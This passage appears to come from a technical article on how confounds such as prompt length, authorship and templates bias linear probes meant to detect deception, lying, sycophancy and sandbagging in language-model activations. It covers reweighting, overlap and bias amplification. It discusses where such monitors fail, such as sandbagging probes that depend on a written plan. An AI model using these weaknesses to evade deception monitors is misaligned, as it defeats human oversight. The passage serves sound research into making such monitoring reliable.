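Discarding prompts at random until each cell has 100 does change the result. Length and deception are then uncorrelated, so the 450s and the right side of the second equation become zero. This makes $c = 0$ and the signal part a multiple of $u$. Accuracy is the same in all four cells, but only about 53%, because 400 prompts are too few to estimate a single faint direction among 5,120 accurately. If deception and length both moved activations five times as far, accuracy would be about 92% in every cell.

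The approximation treats the noise vectors as orthogonal. Each pair nearly is, but the small overlaps among 1,000 of them add up. Allowing for these overlaps lowers the length part from about 1.4 to about 1.3, and a few per cent of the prompts end up with margins above 1. Doubling the effects of deception and length would reduce the length part further, to about 0.8. Adding more dimensions of noise would instead raise it towards 1.8, the value for an unweighted mean difference.

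### Why the smallest direction favours the confound

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analyses a model with the same structure, in which one feature carries the label, another carries the confound, and many noise features let the classifier memorise examples. A classifier that relies on the confound has to memorise only the exceptions, such as short deceptive prompts, while one that relies on the concept has to memorise every example whose concept signal is too noisy. Memorising an example makes $w$ longer, so the shortest $w$ relies on the confound if exceptions are rare and the confound is easier to read than the concept.

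They prove that this can make a classifier worse than guessing in its worst cell. In their theorem, the exceptions make up at most one example in 2,001, and the confound is much less noisy than the concept. With enough noise features, the error rate in the worst cell is at least two thirds, whereas weighted logistic regression without noise features can keep it below a quarter. The theorem assumes extreme imbalance, but they found the same pattern in experiments under milder conditions.

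One of those experiments is close to probing. Sagawa and colleagues passed photographs of birds through a fixed, pretrained network, expanded the activations into random features, and trained a weighted logistic regression to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. With 90 random features, the classifier made some training errors, and its error rate in the worst cell was 26.6%. Classifiers with enough features to fit the training data perfectly had a lower average error, but their worst-cell error was at least 42.4%. In simulations with cells of equal size, adding features no longer increased the worst-cell error.

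### Making the weights count

A simple check is to fit the probe with and without weights and compare the two directions. If the cells are unbalanced and the directions are nearly the same, the weights probably had no effect.

A mean-difference probe avoids the problem because it averages activations and does not fit the labels. In the 5,120-dimensional example, the weighted mean difference is $u$ plus sampling noise. Weighting also uses the data better than discarding prompts, with an effective sample size of 640 instead of 400. When the effects are five times as strong, the weighted probe's accuracy is about 95% in every cell, compared with 92% after discarding. However, unlike a discriminative probe, it cannot subtract noise or the effect of an overlapping confound direction.

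A **strong L2 penalty** keeps $w$ small enough that training errors remain, so the weights $\omega_i$ can affect the fit. The table shows the length part of the example's least-squares probe, which minimises $\sum_i \omega_i(y_i - w\cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Length part, no weights | Length part, stabilised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 5,120 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
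| 51,200 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| 512,000 | 1.80 | 0.03 |

The weights have most of their effect only when the penalty is large compared with the squared length of the noise vectors. Without weights, the penalty makes the confound slightly worse. As the penalty grows, the probe approaches a difference of means, weighted or unweighted, so a very strong penalty also loses the advantages of a discriminative fit.

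Byrd and Lipton found that a modest L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect in their image classifiers, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They object that the penalty then determines how much the weights matter, though the two are meant to serve different purposes. For a probe, that means choosing the penalty by its results in the small cells, where held-out prompts are scarcest. Choosing it by average accuracy could hurt the worst cell, because Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger penalties helped that cell but raised the average error.

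Stopping training early can preserve the effect of the weights. The first gradient step from $w = 0$ moves logistic regression exactly along the weighted mean difference, provided the two classes have equal total weight. The effect of the weights then gradually fades with further steps. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights ends with the same predictions. Early stopping adds no computation, but no general rule gives the right step, so it again has to be chosen using held-out prompts in the small cells.

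Reducing the activations to, say, 50 dimensions before fitting would make the classes in the example overlap, so the weights would matter again. However, the usual method, *principal component analysis*, keeps the directions in which activations vary most. Here the variance is 3.25 along $v$ and 1.25 along $u$, so it would keep the length direction $v$ before the deception direction $u$.

Having fewer dimensions than examples does not make the standard weights correct. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the retraining of a network's last layer, which is a linear classifier on activations. For a rare class with share $\pi$ of the examples, the standard weight relative to the common class is $(1-\pi)/\pi$. With squared loss, Gaussian classes and $\delta$ dimensions per example, they show that equal error rates require

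$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

If 20% of 1,000 examples belong to the rare class and the activations have 200 dimensions, the formula gives that class a weight of 7 instead of 4. At 400 dimensions it diverges, and beyond that no weight equalises the errors. The formula is for rare classes, so it doesn't give the right weights for a confound, but it shows that weights can become less effective well before the data become separable.

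The relevant number of dimensions may be much smaller than the length of the vector. In two image tasks, Stromberg and colleagues found that 99% of the variance in last-layer activations was captured by three principal components in one task and two in the other. Using those numbers in the formula gave better weights than the standard ratio when retraining examples were scarce. But they had already trained the networks on the same tasks, which probably concentrated the variance in a few useful directions. A language model's activations are used for many things besides representing deception.

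Subsampling, which discards prompts from the large cells, works on separable data because it removes those prompts' constraints. To recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this balanced subset had a worst-cell error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weights. Their average errors were almost the same. But Stromberg and colleagues found that well-chosen weights beat subsampling when there were fewer dimensions than examples. Discarding data raises the number of dimensions per example, by a factor of 2.5 for a class with a 20% share, so subsampling is most useful when the data would be separable anyway.

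The remaining option is a margin-adjusted loss, which requires larger margins in the small cells. In the example, requiring a margin of about 3.8 for the 200 prompts in the small cells and 1 for the other 800 completely removes the length part of the probe's direction, which then equals the weighted mean difference.

Kini and colleagues build such requirements into the logistic loss. Their version for a single example is

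$$\omega\,\log\left(1 + e^{\iota}\,e^{-\Delta\,m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the margin and the constants $\omega$, $\iota$ and $\Delta$ can differ between cells. On separable data, $\omega$ and $\iota$ lose their effect because they only shift the margin by a constant. The factor $\Delta$ multiplies the margin, so its effect remains however large the margins get. Halving $\Delta$ for a cell doubles the margin that its examples need.

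On the waterbird photographs, training a whole network with the ordinary loss gave 68.1% accuracy in the worst cell. Adjusting only $\iota$ raised this to 70.1%, and adjusting both $\iota$ and $\Delta$ raised it to 76.7%. The method requires choosing extra constants for every cell. It also works badly with early stopping, because a small $\Delta$ shrinks a cell's first gradient steps, so the loss can initially favour the large cells.

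Wang and colleagues instead change the tail of the loss so that it falls as $1/m$ in the margin $m$, not exponentially. The terms that the weights multiply then stay comparable in size across examples, so the limiting direction depends on the weights. Ordinary inverse-probability weights would still correct only part of the imbalance, because each margin grows only as the cube root of its weight when nearly orthogonal noise dominates. Margins in a ratio of 4 to 1 therefore require weights in a ratio of 64 to 1. For unbalanced classes, Wang and colleagues also recommend cubing the usual ratio. With suitable weights, their loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to nine percentage points in test accuracy.

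## Positivity: when concept and confound rarely or never come apart

Weights, subsampling and margin adjustments all need prompts in every cell, a requirement called positivity or overlap. When some cells have very few prompts, those prompts get very large weights. Weighting can't correct for an empty cell, because there are no prompts in it to weight.

### Ten prompts with half the weight

Suppose the 1,000 prompts fall into cells of 495, 5, 5 and 495 instead of 400, 100, 100 and 400. Only one long prompt in 100 is honest, and only one short prompt in 100 is deceptive. The stabilised weights are $0.5/0.99 \approx 0.505$ in the large cells and $0.5/0.01 = 50$ in the small ones. Every cell still counts as 250 prompts, but ten prompts now carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size falls from 640 to

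$$\frac{1000^2}{990 \times 0.505^2 + 10 \times 50^2} \approx 40.$$

The weighted mean difference still equals $u$ on average, but the estimate from a single sample can be far from $u$. In the 5,120-dimensional example with effects five times as strong, the weighted mean-difference probe labelled about 95% of new prompts correctly. With these cells it would label only about 70% correctly.

The ten prompts can also introduce new confounds. If 20% of prompts have some property unrelated to deception or length, such as mentioning money, its frequency in the two classes would typically differ by chance by about 2.5 percentage points without weights. Weighting raises this to about 13 points, because five prompts then make up half of each class's weight. A single labelling mistake in a small cell affects a tenth of its class's weight.

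Adding prompts helps most when they go into the small cells. Another 1,000 prompts gathered in the same way would raise the effective sample size to about 80, while writing 95 extra prompts for each small cell would raise it to about 670.

### Truncation, trimming and overlap weights

If nobody can write new prompts, there are several ways to limit the weights. To see how they differ, suppose that prompts come in three lengths, which move activations by $0$, $1.5v$ and $3v$:

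| Length | Deceptive | Honest | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 396 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Long | 396 | 4 | 0.99 |

Truncating the propensity scores at 0.1 and 0.9 would limit the stabilised weights here to 5. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* reports that, in simulations of treatments that change over time, capping weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles could reduce variance substantially, but tighter caps usually added bias.

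*Trimming* drops the prompts with extreme scores. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, looked for the part of a sample in which an average effect can be estimated most precisely. Dropping units shrinks the sample but also removes the largest weights, and the best cutoff balances these two effects. They found that discarding all units with scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 is a good approximation to the best cutoff for a wide range of distributions.

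*Moving the Goalposts* (2006), a longer working version of the same paper, applies the exact rule to a well-known job training dataset in which most of the untrained people were very unlike the trained ones. The rule discards 2,363 of 2,675 people and reduces the variance of the estimated average effect by a factor of 160,000.

The rule of thumb can also wrongly discard an entire dataset. It would do so with cells of 495, 5, 5 and 495, where every prompt has a score of 0.99 or 0.01. Minimising the variance would keep all 1,000 prompts, because short and long prompts are equally hard to compare and dropping either group would only halve the sample.

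Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, propose a method without a cutoff. Their *overlap weights* give each example the probability of the label it does *not* have, which is $1 - e(c)$ for a deceptive prompt and $e(c)$ for an honest one. A share $e(c)$ of the prompts at confound value $c$ are deceptive and a share $1 - e(c)$ are honest, so both classes end up with the same weighted total, proportional to

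$$P(c)\,e(c)\,(1 - e(c)).$$

The confound therefore has the same distribution in both classes, and no weight can exceed 1. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, these weights give the smallest large-sample variance of any weights that balance the groups in this way.

Overlap weights have another convenient property when the scores come from a logistic regression. Fitting that regression by maximum likelihood makes $\sum_i c_i (Z_i - \hat{e}_i) = 0$ for every covariate in the model. Splitting the sum by label gives

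$$\sum_{i:\,Z_i=1} c_i\,(1 - \hat{e}_i) = \sum_{i:\,Z_i=0} c_i\,\hat{e}_i,$$

and the model's intercept gives the same equation with $c_i = 1$. The weighted means of each covariate are therefore exactly equal in the two classes, even if the logistic model is wrong.

The table shows what each method does to the three-length example.

| Adjustment | Effective sample size | Short, medium, long (deceptive) | Short, medium, long (honest) | Length part of mean difference |
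|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1%, 20%, 79% | 79%, 20%, 1% | $2.35v$ |
| Stabilised weights | 49 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 40%, 20%, 40% | $0$ |
| Truncation at 0.1 and 0.9 | 718 | 6%, 29%, 65% | 65%, 29%, 6% | $1.76v$ |
| Trimming | 200 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% | $0$ |
| Overlap weights | 232 | 7%, 86%, 7% | 7%, 86%, 7% | $0$ |

Truncation leaves three quarters of the confound in place, although it has the best effective sample size. Trimming and overlap weights remove the confound by changing which prompts the effect is averaged over. Stabilised weights estimate the average effect of deception over all the prompts, trimming estimates it over medium prompts only, and overlap weights estimate it over mostly medium prompts. If deception moves activations in the same way at every length, all three estimate $u$, and overlap weights do so most precisely. If it doesn't, the trimmed probe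 contains no information about short deceptive prompts, which may be the ones an operator most wants to catch.

Li and colleagues argue that the new question is often the better one. In medicine, the patients with middling scores are those for whom doctors disagree about the treatment, so research on them is especially useful. Li and colleagues also compare medical spending by white and Asian Americans. Ordinary weights gave one Asian woman with an extreme body mass index a third of the total weight of the 1,446 Asian respondents, and the two groups then differed more in body mass index than they had without weights. For white and Hispanic Americans, the estimated spending gap ranged from \$611 to \$1,380 depending on how the researchers truncated or trimmed the scores.

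The argument is weaker for prompts, because a prompt's propensity score reflects how someone assembled the dataset, and prompts of ambiguous length have no special importance for a monitor. Overlap weights keep their statistical advantage only if some prompts have intermediate propensity scores. With cells of 495, 5, 5 and 495, none do, so overlap weights have the same 99-to-1 ratio as stabilised weights and the effective sample size stays at 40.

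### Empty cells

If all 500 deceptive prompts are long and all 500 honest ones are short, the formula for the weights divides by zero for the two missing cells, but software computes weights only for prompts that exist. Given its length, each of those prompts has its label with probability 1, so each gets a stabilised weight of 0.5. The program reports no error and an effective sample size of 1,000, and the weighted probe is identical to the unweighted one. Two of the usual checks reveal the failure. The weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and the standardised mean difference for length is infinite because length does not vary within either class.

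No method, however elaborate, can distinguish $u$ from a mixture of $u$ and $v$ using only these 1,000 prompts. The data contain two clusters of activations, with means $0$ and $u + 3v$. For any vector $k$, the clusters would be the same if deception moved activations by $u + k$ and the difference in length moved them by $3v - k$, because the sum is still $u + 3v$. The two explanations differ only in their predictions for short deceptive prompts and long honest ones, and the dataset contains neither.

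Separating $u$ and $v$ requires a further assumption. One could estimate $3v$ from other honest prompts of varying length and subtract it from $u + 3v$, assuming that length has the same effect in the new prompts as in the old ones and the same effect on deceptive prompts as on honest ones. Assuming only that $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal is not enough, because there are infinitely many ways to split a vector into two orthogonal parts. If only one cell is empty, a weaker assumption will do. For example, without long honest prompts, the analyst can still estimate the effect of deception from the short prompts, but has to assume that the effect is the same for long prompts.

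Whether more data would help depends on why the cells are empty. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes *stochastic* violations, where a possible combination happens to be missing, from *deterministic* ones, where the combination cannot occur. For instance, people born without a uterus can't have a hysterectomy. If one short prompt in 100 is deceptive and one long prompt in 100 is honest, a dataset with 100 prompts of each length has about a 60% chance of lacking at least one of these combinations. A larger sample would probably contain both. But speakers don't believe the statements they lie about, so no amount of data would make it possible to balance a lying dataset on the speaker's belief.

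Datasets that take each class from a different source are an intermediate case. Sampling more texts from the same sources never fills the empty cells, but someone could write the missing texts.

### What probes learn from two cells

When the training data has no short deceptive or long honest prompts, a mean-difference probe learns $w = u + 3v$. Short honest prompts score 0 on average and long deceptive ones score 10, so the threshold is 5. Short deceptive prompts average 1, and long honest ones average 9. With Gaussian noise, the probe correctly classifies about 94% of prompts like those it trained on, but it detects only about 10% of short deceptive prompts.

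The property that moves activations further always wins this contest. If one property moves them by $a$ and the other by $b$, the probe's direction is $a + b$. The average scores of the two missing cells differ by

$$(a + b) \cdot (a - b) = \|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2,$$

in which the dot product of $a$ and $b$ has cancelled. It makes no difference whether the two directions overlap.

A 2026 experiment on "feature strength" tested this in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. It used 37 yes-or-no properties of texts, such as being in Spanish, containing computer code or asserting something false. For each of 663 pairs of properties, another language model wrote passages for all four combinations. Classifiers then trained on only two opposite combinations, such as Spanish code and English prose. Their results on the other two, Spanish prose and English code, showed which property they had learned. Swapping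 the training and test combinations gave a second contest between the two properties in each pair, for 1,326 contests in total.

The researchers gave each property a single strength, like a chess rating, and predicted each contest from the difference between the two strengths. For probes on activations averaged over the passage, strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted the winner 96.5% of the time. A property's strength also closely followed the size of its mean activation difference, measured with the other property balanced, as the formula predicts. The ranking was almost the same in four other models.

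The ranking is discouraging for safety monitoring because lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest properties, and lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom at every layer. Properties that mark a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Making the weaker property more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, changed which property the probe learned in only one of 663 contests. A probe trained on a deception dataset with an empty cell will therefore probably learn the other property.

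Adding counterexamples, which were texts from the missing cells labelled by the weaker property, moved classifiers towards that property. The effect depended on the number of these texts, not their share of the training set. That fits the arithmetic above, since weighting can raise the share of a small cell but not the number of different prompts in it. Classifiers trained on three of the four cells got the fourth right in 69% of cases. The failures were mostly for safety-related properties such as lying.

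The researchers report that an AI system carried out most of the work and that they did not review the code in detail. They think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong, but they put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%. They worry most about the quality of the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. The result also has limited implications for deception, because "lying" here means only that a passage the model reads contains a false claim. A model that is itself deceiving someone may represent the deception more strongly.

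### A dataset in which source and label coincide

Empty cells also make it hard to show that a probe has learned the confound. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model represents different kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A logistic-regression probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B classified the three kinds with 100% accuracy.

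Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each activation from the task's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on the remainder was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the original separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because source and reasoning type matched one to one. Every deductive task came from LogiQA, every LogiQA task counted as deductive, and the same was true of the other two pairs, so six of the nine combinations of source and reasoning type were empty. Subtracting what source predicts therefore removes nearly all of the difference between the three class means, whatever caused that difference.

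A model that represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly and ignored format would have different mean activations for each kind. The regression would attribute these differences to source, and the second probe would fall to chance. A model that represented only format would give the same result, so the test cannot favour either hypothesis. Sahoo and colleagues nearly concede this in their limitations, where they write that the regression may remove genuine signal. They leave a test that removes only option count and response length to future work.

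Their other evidence is also weak. A classifier that used only the number of answer options scored 33.3%, which they read as confirming that option count is easy to exploit, but guessing would score the same. Only αNLI has two options, so a classifier that used option count properly would identify all the abductive tasks and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 66.7%. They also tried a probe on LogiQA and ARC alone, which both have four options, and it was still nearly perfect. Option count cannot explain that result, but vocabulary or subject matter could, as could a difference in reasoning.

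Two further experiments didn't rely on probe accuracy. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, and the closest description matched the benchmark's intended type in 42.5% of cases. They call this near random, but if the figure covers all 750 tasks, it is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance. In the second, they added the difference between two class means to the model's activations while it attempted tasks it had got wrong before. It then solved 40.0% of them, versus 31.7% when they added random directions of the same size. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment used at most 15 tasks and could have detected only a very large effect.

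The probe may well have learned to recognise the benchmarks, since they differ in obvious ways. Its 100% accuracy is no evidence of a reasoning representation, because a probe trained to predict the source also gets 100%. To decide between the two explanations, we need data in some of the empty cells, for example different kinds of reasoning from a single benchmark, which Sahoo and colleagues also recommend.

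### Covariates that reveal the label

Positivity can fail even when every combination of the label and the obvious confounds has many examples. As Im and Cho warned, every covariate added to guard against unmeasured confounding makes positivity harder to satisfy. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, study *strict overlap*, the requirement that all propensity scores lie between some $\eta$ and $1 - \eta$. They point out that no classifier can then predict the label from the covariates with accuracy above $1 - \eta$, because even the best guess is wrong with probability at least $\eta$.

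This limit stays the same however many covariates there are, so when there are many, each can differ only slightly between the classes on average. For two equally large classes, independent covariates with a variance of 1, and $\eta = 0.1$, D'Amour and colleagues' bound implies that the average gap between the class means of $p$ covariates is at most $2.67/\sqrt{p}$. With 5,120 covariates, that is 0.04 standard deviations, and few real datasets are so well balanced.

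A text embedding, a vector that a language model computes to summarise a text, is an extreme choice of covariate. It captures many possible confounds at once, but if it also captures the concept, it pushes every propensity score towards 0 or 1, as the full text does. Neubrander and colleagues call this the confounder trap. It can occur even if deceptive and honest texts are well matched in everything else.

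Their overlap bound shows how quickly this happens. Let $e_b$ be the propensity score given an embedding $b$, and let $R_b$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve when predicting the label from $b$. Then for any margin $\alpha$ below one half,

$$P(\alpha \le e_b \le 1 - \alpha) \le \frac{R_b}{\alpha}.$$

For a text with score $e_b$, the best guess is wrong with probability $\min(e_b, 1 - e_b)$. That probability is at least $\alpha$ for every text whose score lies between the two limits, so the average error $R_b$ is at least $\alpha$ times the share of such texts.

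If a classifier predicts the label from the embedding with 99% accuracy on new texts, then $R_b$ is at most about 0.01, and at most 10% of texts can have a score between 0.1 and 0.9. But a higher error rate doesn't guarantee good overlap. An error rate of 20% can occur when overlap is good everywhere, but also when 60% of the texts have scores of exactly 0 or 1 and the other 40% have scores of 0.5.

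For probes, the bound rules out using the network's own activations as a catch-all covariate. A propensity model on activations is itself a probe, and the more accurately it predicts the concept, the fewer prompts have usable weights. Activations are also the outcome here, so adjusting for them would remove the effect that the weighted mean difference should estimate.

### Masking the concept before summarising the text

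To remedy this, Neubrander and colleagues hide the words that define the label before computing the summary. In their example, the label is whether a product review is positive or negative, and the confound is the product category. "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" become "I [MASK] this book" and "I [MASK] this movie". A summary of the masked reviews can still distinguish books from movies, but it is no longer computed from the words that give away the label.

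They prove that this preserves overlap if the masked text carries no information about the label beyond what the true confounds carry. The propensity score for a masked text is then an average of the true propensity scores of all texts with the same masked version. If each of those scores lies between $\alpha^*$ and $1 - \alpha^*$, so does their average.

Neubrander and colleagues first tested masking on simulated documents, each summarised by its topic proportions, with a true effect of 0.5. With the full text, 99.98% of documents had propensity scores outside 0.1 to 0.9, and the weighted estimate had a bias of 0.090, hardly better than the 0.110 of a plain difference in means. After they deleted the defining words, 1.7% of documents had extreme scores and the bias was 0.009. Erasing everything in the topic proportions that linearly predicts the label also restored overlap, but left a bias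 of 0.110 because it also removed the confounds.

The second test used real Amazon reviews with simulated purchase outcomes. It used a small language model to estimate outcomes from the text instead of weighting. The model trained on masked reviews had the lowest mean squared error in three of the four settings and was close to the best in the fourth. From 87% to 98% of its propensity scores were between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 2% to 6% for a similar method trained on the full text.

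The overlap figures exaggerate the effect of masking, because the training procedure also penalised scores outside that range, aiming for 90% inside it. With masking but no penalty, only 16% to 27% of the scores were inside. The estimates were still good, and for yes-or-no outcomes with strong confounding, the mean squared error was less than half as large without the penalty (0.0051 against 0.0115). Forcing scores into a range can evidently remove information about real confounds. The design also favoured masking, because Neubrander and colleagues took the simulated confounds from the masked text, so masking could not hide them.

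Masking requires a list of the words that define the concept. Sentiment nearly has one, but deception doesn't, since any sentence can be a lie in the right circumstances. If a dataset produces lies by instructing a model to play a persona, someone could mask the instruction before computing a topic summary, but the model's answer would still be false, and a good enough embedding might reveal that. For a deception probe, it is safer to build the propensity model from a few named properties, such as length, topic and format, and to check how well they predict the label before computing any weights.

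## Confounds that were not measured

A propensity model built from a few named properties keeps the weights usable, but it balances only those properties and whatever depends on them. Suppose the 1,000 prompts also differ in authorship, which nobody recorded. Let $U = 1$ if another language model wrote the prompt and $U = -1$ if a person did. Code length in the same way, with $C = 1$ for long and $C = -1$ for short, and let activations follow

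$$x = Z\,u + 1.5\,C\,v + 1.5\,U\,h + \text{noise}.$$

The direction $h$ is at right angles to $u$ and $v$. Length still moves activations by $3v$, and authorship moves them equally far along $h$. The mean difference, weighted or not, is

$$u + 1.5\,\Delta_C\,v + 1.5\,\Delta_U\,h,$$

where $\Delta_C$ and $\Delta_U$ are the differences between the two classes' average values of $C$ and $U$. An omitted confound therefore adds its own direction, multiplied by its effect and its remaining imbalance.

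Weighting on length makes $\Delta_C$ zero. If model-written prompts are more often deceptive only because they are longer, the weights also make $\Delta_U$ zero. Otherwise some imbalance remains, and weighting can increase it.

### Bias amplification

Suppose that length and authorship are independent, each value is equally common, and the probability of deception is

$$P(Z = 1 \mid C, U) = 0.5 + 0.3\,C + 0.1\,U.$$

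| Length | Author | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Model | 225 | 25 |
| Long | Person | 175 | 75 |
| Short | Model | 75 | 175 |
| Short | Person | 25 | 225 |

If we ignore authorship, the cell counts are again 400, 100, 100 and 400, so an analyst who recorded only length would notice nothing unusual. Models wrote 60% of the deceptive prompts and 40% of the honest ones. $U$ averages 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, an imbalance of 0.4.

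Weighting on length gives each short deceptive prompt four times the weight of a long one. Models wrote 75% of the short deceptive prompts and 56% of the long ones, so the model-written share of the deceptive class rises to 65.6%. In the honest class, it falls to 34.4%. The imbalance in $U$ grows from 0.4 to 0.625.

The reason is that the difference between the class averages of $U$ equals the covariance of $U$ and $Z$ divided by the variance of $Z$. The covariance is 0.1 in the whole sample and also among prompts of one length. But the variance of $Z$ is 0.25 in the whole sample and only $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ at a given length:

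$$\frac{0.1}{0.25} = 0.4, \qquad \frac{0.1}{0.16} = 0.625.$$

Prompt length explains 36% of the variation in the label. Among prompts of the same length, authorship explains a larger share of the remaining variation.

Pearl (2012) derives the same result for linear models in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*. If a variable has correlation $c$ with the treatment and affects the outcome only through it, adjusting for that variable multiplies any existing confounding bias by $1/(1 - c^2)$. Length has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, so the factor is $1/(1 - 0.36) = 1.5625$, which raises the bias from 0.4 to 0.625. Pearl notes that matching, regression and inverse probability weighting all have this problem.

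Weighting is still worthwhile in the example, because length also moves activations. The unweighted mean difference is $u + 1.8v + 0.6h$, and the weighted one is $u + 0.94h$, so the cosine with $u$ rises from 0.47 to 0.73. Weighting would make the unwanted part of the difference longer only if authorship moved activations more than 2.5 times as far as length. However, the weighted probe is more sensitive to authorship: changing the author from a person to a model raises its score by 2.8, compared with 1.8 for the unweighted probe. This matters if authorship varies more than length in deployment.

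Weighting on a property that predicts the label but doesn't affect activations, such as a prompt's collection batch, has no such benefit and can amplify other confounds. The exception is when the batch number stands in for an unrecorded difference between batches. Pearl recommends choosing covariates by their importance for the outcome rather than by how well they predict treatment. For a probe, that means prioritizing the properties that change activations most among prompts with the same label.

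Researchers disagree about how often amplification matters in practice. Stokes, Steele and Shrier (2020), in *Causal Simulation Experiments*, argue that some researchers wrongly dismissed it on the basis of earlier simulations. In their simulation, the true effect was 0.7 and ten measured variables explained 90% of the variance in a hidden confounder. Adjusting for all ten raised the bias from 0.43 to 0.73. The adjusted estimate was further from the truth than the unadjusted one in 4,990 of 5,000 runs, and nearly 65% of the adjusted estimates had the wrong sign.

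Those settings are extreme, because the ten variables and the hidden confounder together explain almost all of the treatment's variance, and the ten variables alone explain about 96% of it. A prompt dataset like that would have very large weights and a tiny effective sample size, so the usual checks would give some warning. They give no warning when the amplification is milder, as in the authorship example.

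### What prompt datasets leave unrecorded

Prompt templates are a confound that is easy to overlook. Devbunova trained probes to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user queries. Their median lengths were 248 and 113 characters, so she sampled queries until the two length distributions matched, with 1,076 prompts in each class. The probe then labelled 94.5% of user queries as tests if a language model had rewritten them in a benchmark format. When the same model rewrote queries in a formal academic style without that format, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests. Since neither formality nor model authorship explains the result, the template is the remaining explanation.

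The rewriting introduced another confound, because the model mistakenly filled in answers in some of the queries. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. So an unrecorded property can also hide a probe's reliance on something else.

A text's words may also predict its label. A common check is to train a classifier on word counts alone. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), such a classifier reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets of responses from Gemma-3-12B, at most 0.03 below the activation probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks from word patterns alone.

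*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats word-count baselines. That is a sensible minimum, but word counts miss confounds such as word order and layout. A probe that only matches the baseline doesn't necessarily rely on vocabulary, because it may detect the concept itself in texts whose words also reveal it.

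A more direct test is to remove the revealing text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (Boxo and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that detect sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The revealing text included both system prompts that described the behaviour and model reasoning that discussed it. Filtering out those tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

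Boxo and colleagues also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, almost chance, compared with 0.89. The training may have caused part of the drop by changing how the models represent the behaviour. But *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes a similar weakness in earlier lie detectors, which often fail on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

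A written plan to sandbag is good evidence of sandbagging, so a probe that responds to it isn't wrong. But anyone can read the plan without a probe, and a probe that relies on it fails when there is no plan. Weighting can't correct for this if every sandbagging example in the training data contains a written plan.

If a property was never recorded, the text may still contain traces of it. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2021) gives the example of a patient's socioeconomic status, which is missing from the records but influences what doctors write in their notes. An analyst could adjust for it as usual if the notes revealed it exactly, but no method would work if they contained no trace of it. With a noisy trace, some bias may remain. A summary of each prompt could similarly stand in for template or authorship, although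 a more detailed summary makes positivity harder to satisfy.

### How strong a hidden confound would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) traces sensitivity analysis to a dispute about smoking. Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get lung cancer more often. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain the difference, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. A gap that large seemed unlikely, which strengthened the case that smoking causes lung cancer.

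For weighted estimates, Zhao and colleagues use a model that they credit to a 2006 paper by Tan. It assumes that knowing the hidden confound would change the odds of treatment by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(C,U)\,/\,(1 - e(C,U))}{e(C)\,/\,(1 - e(C))} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

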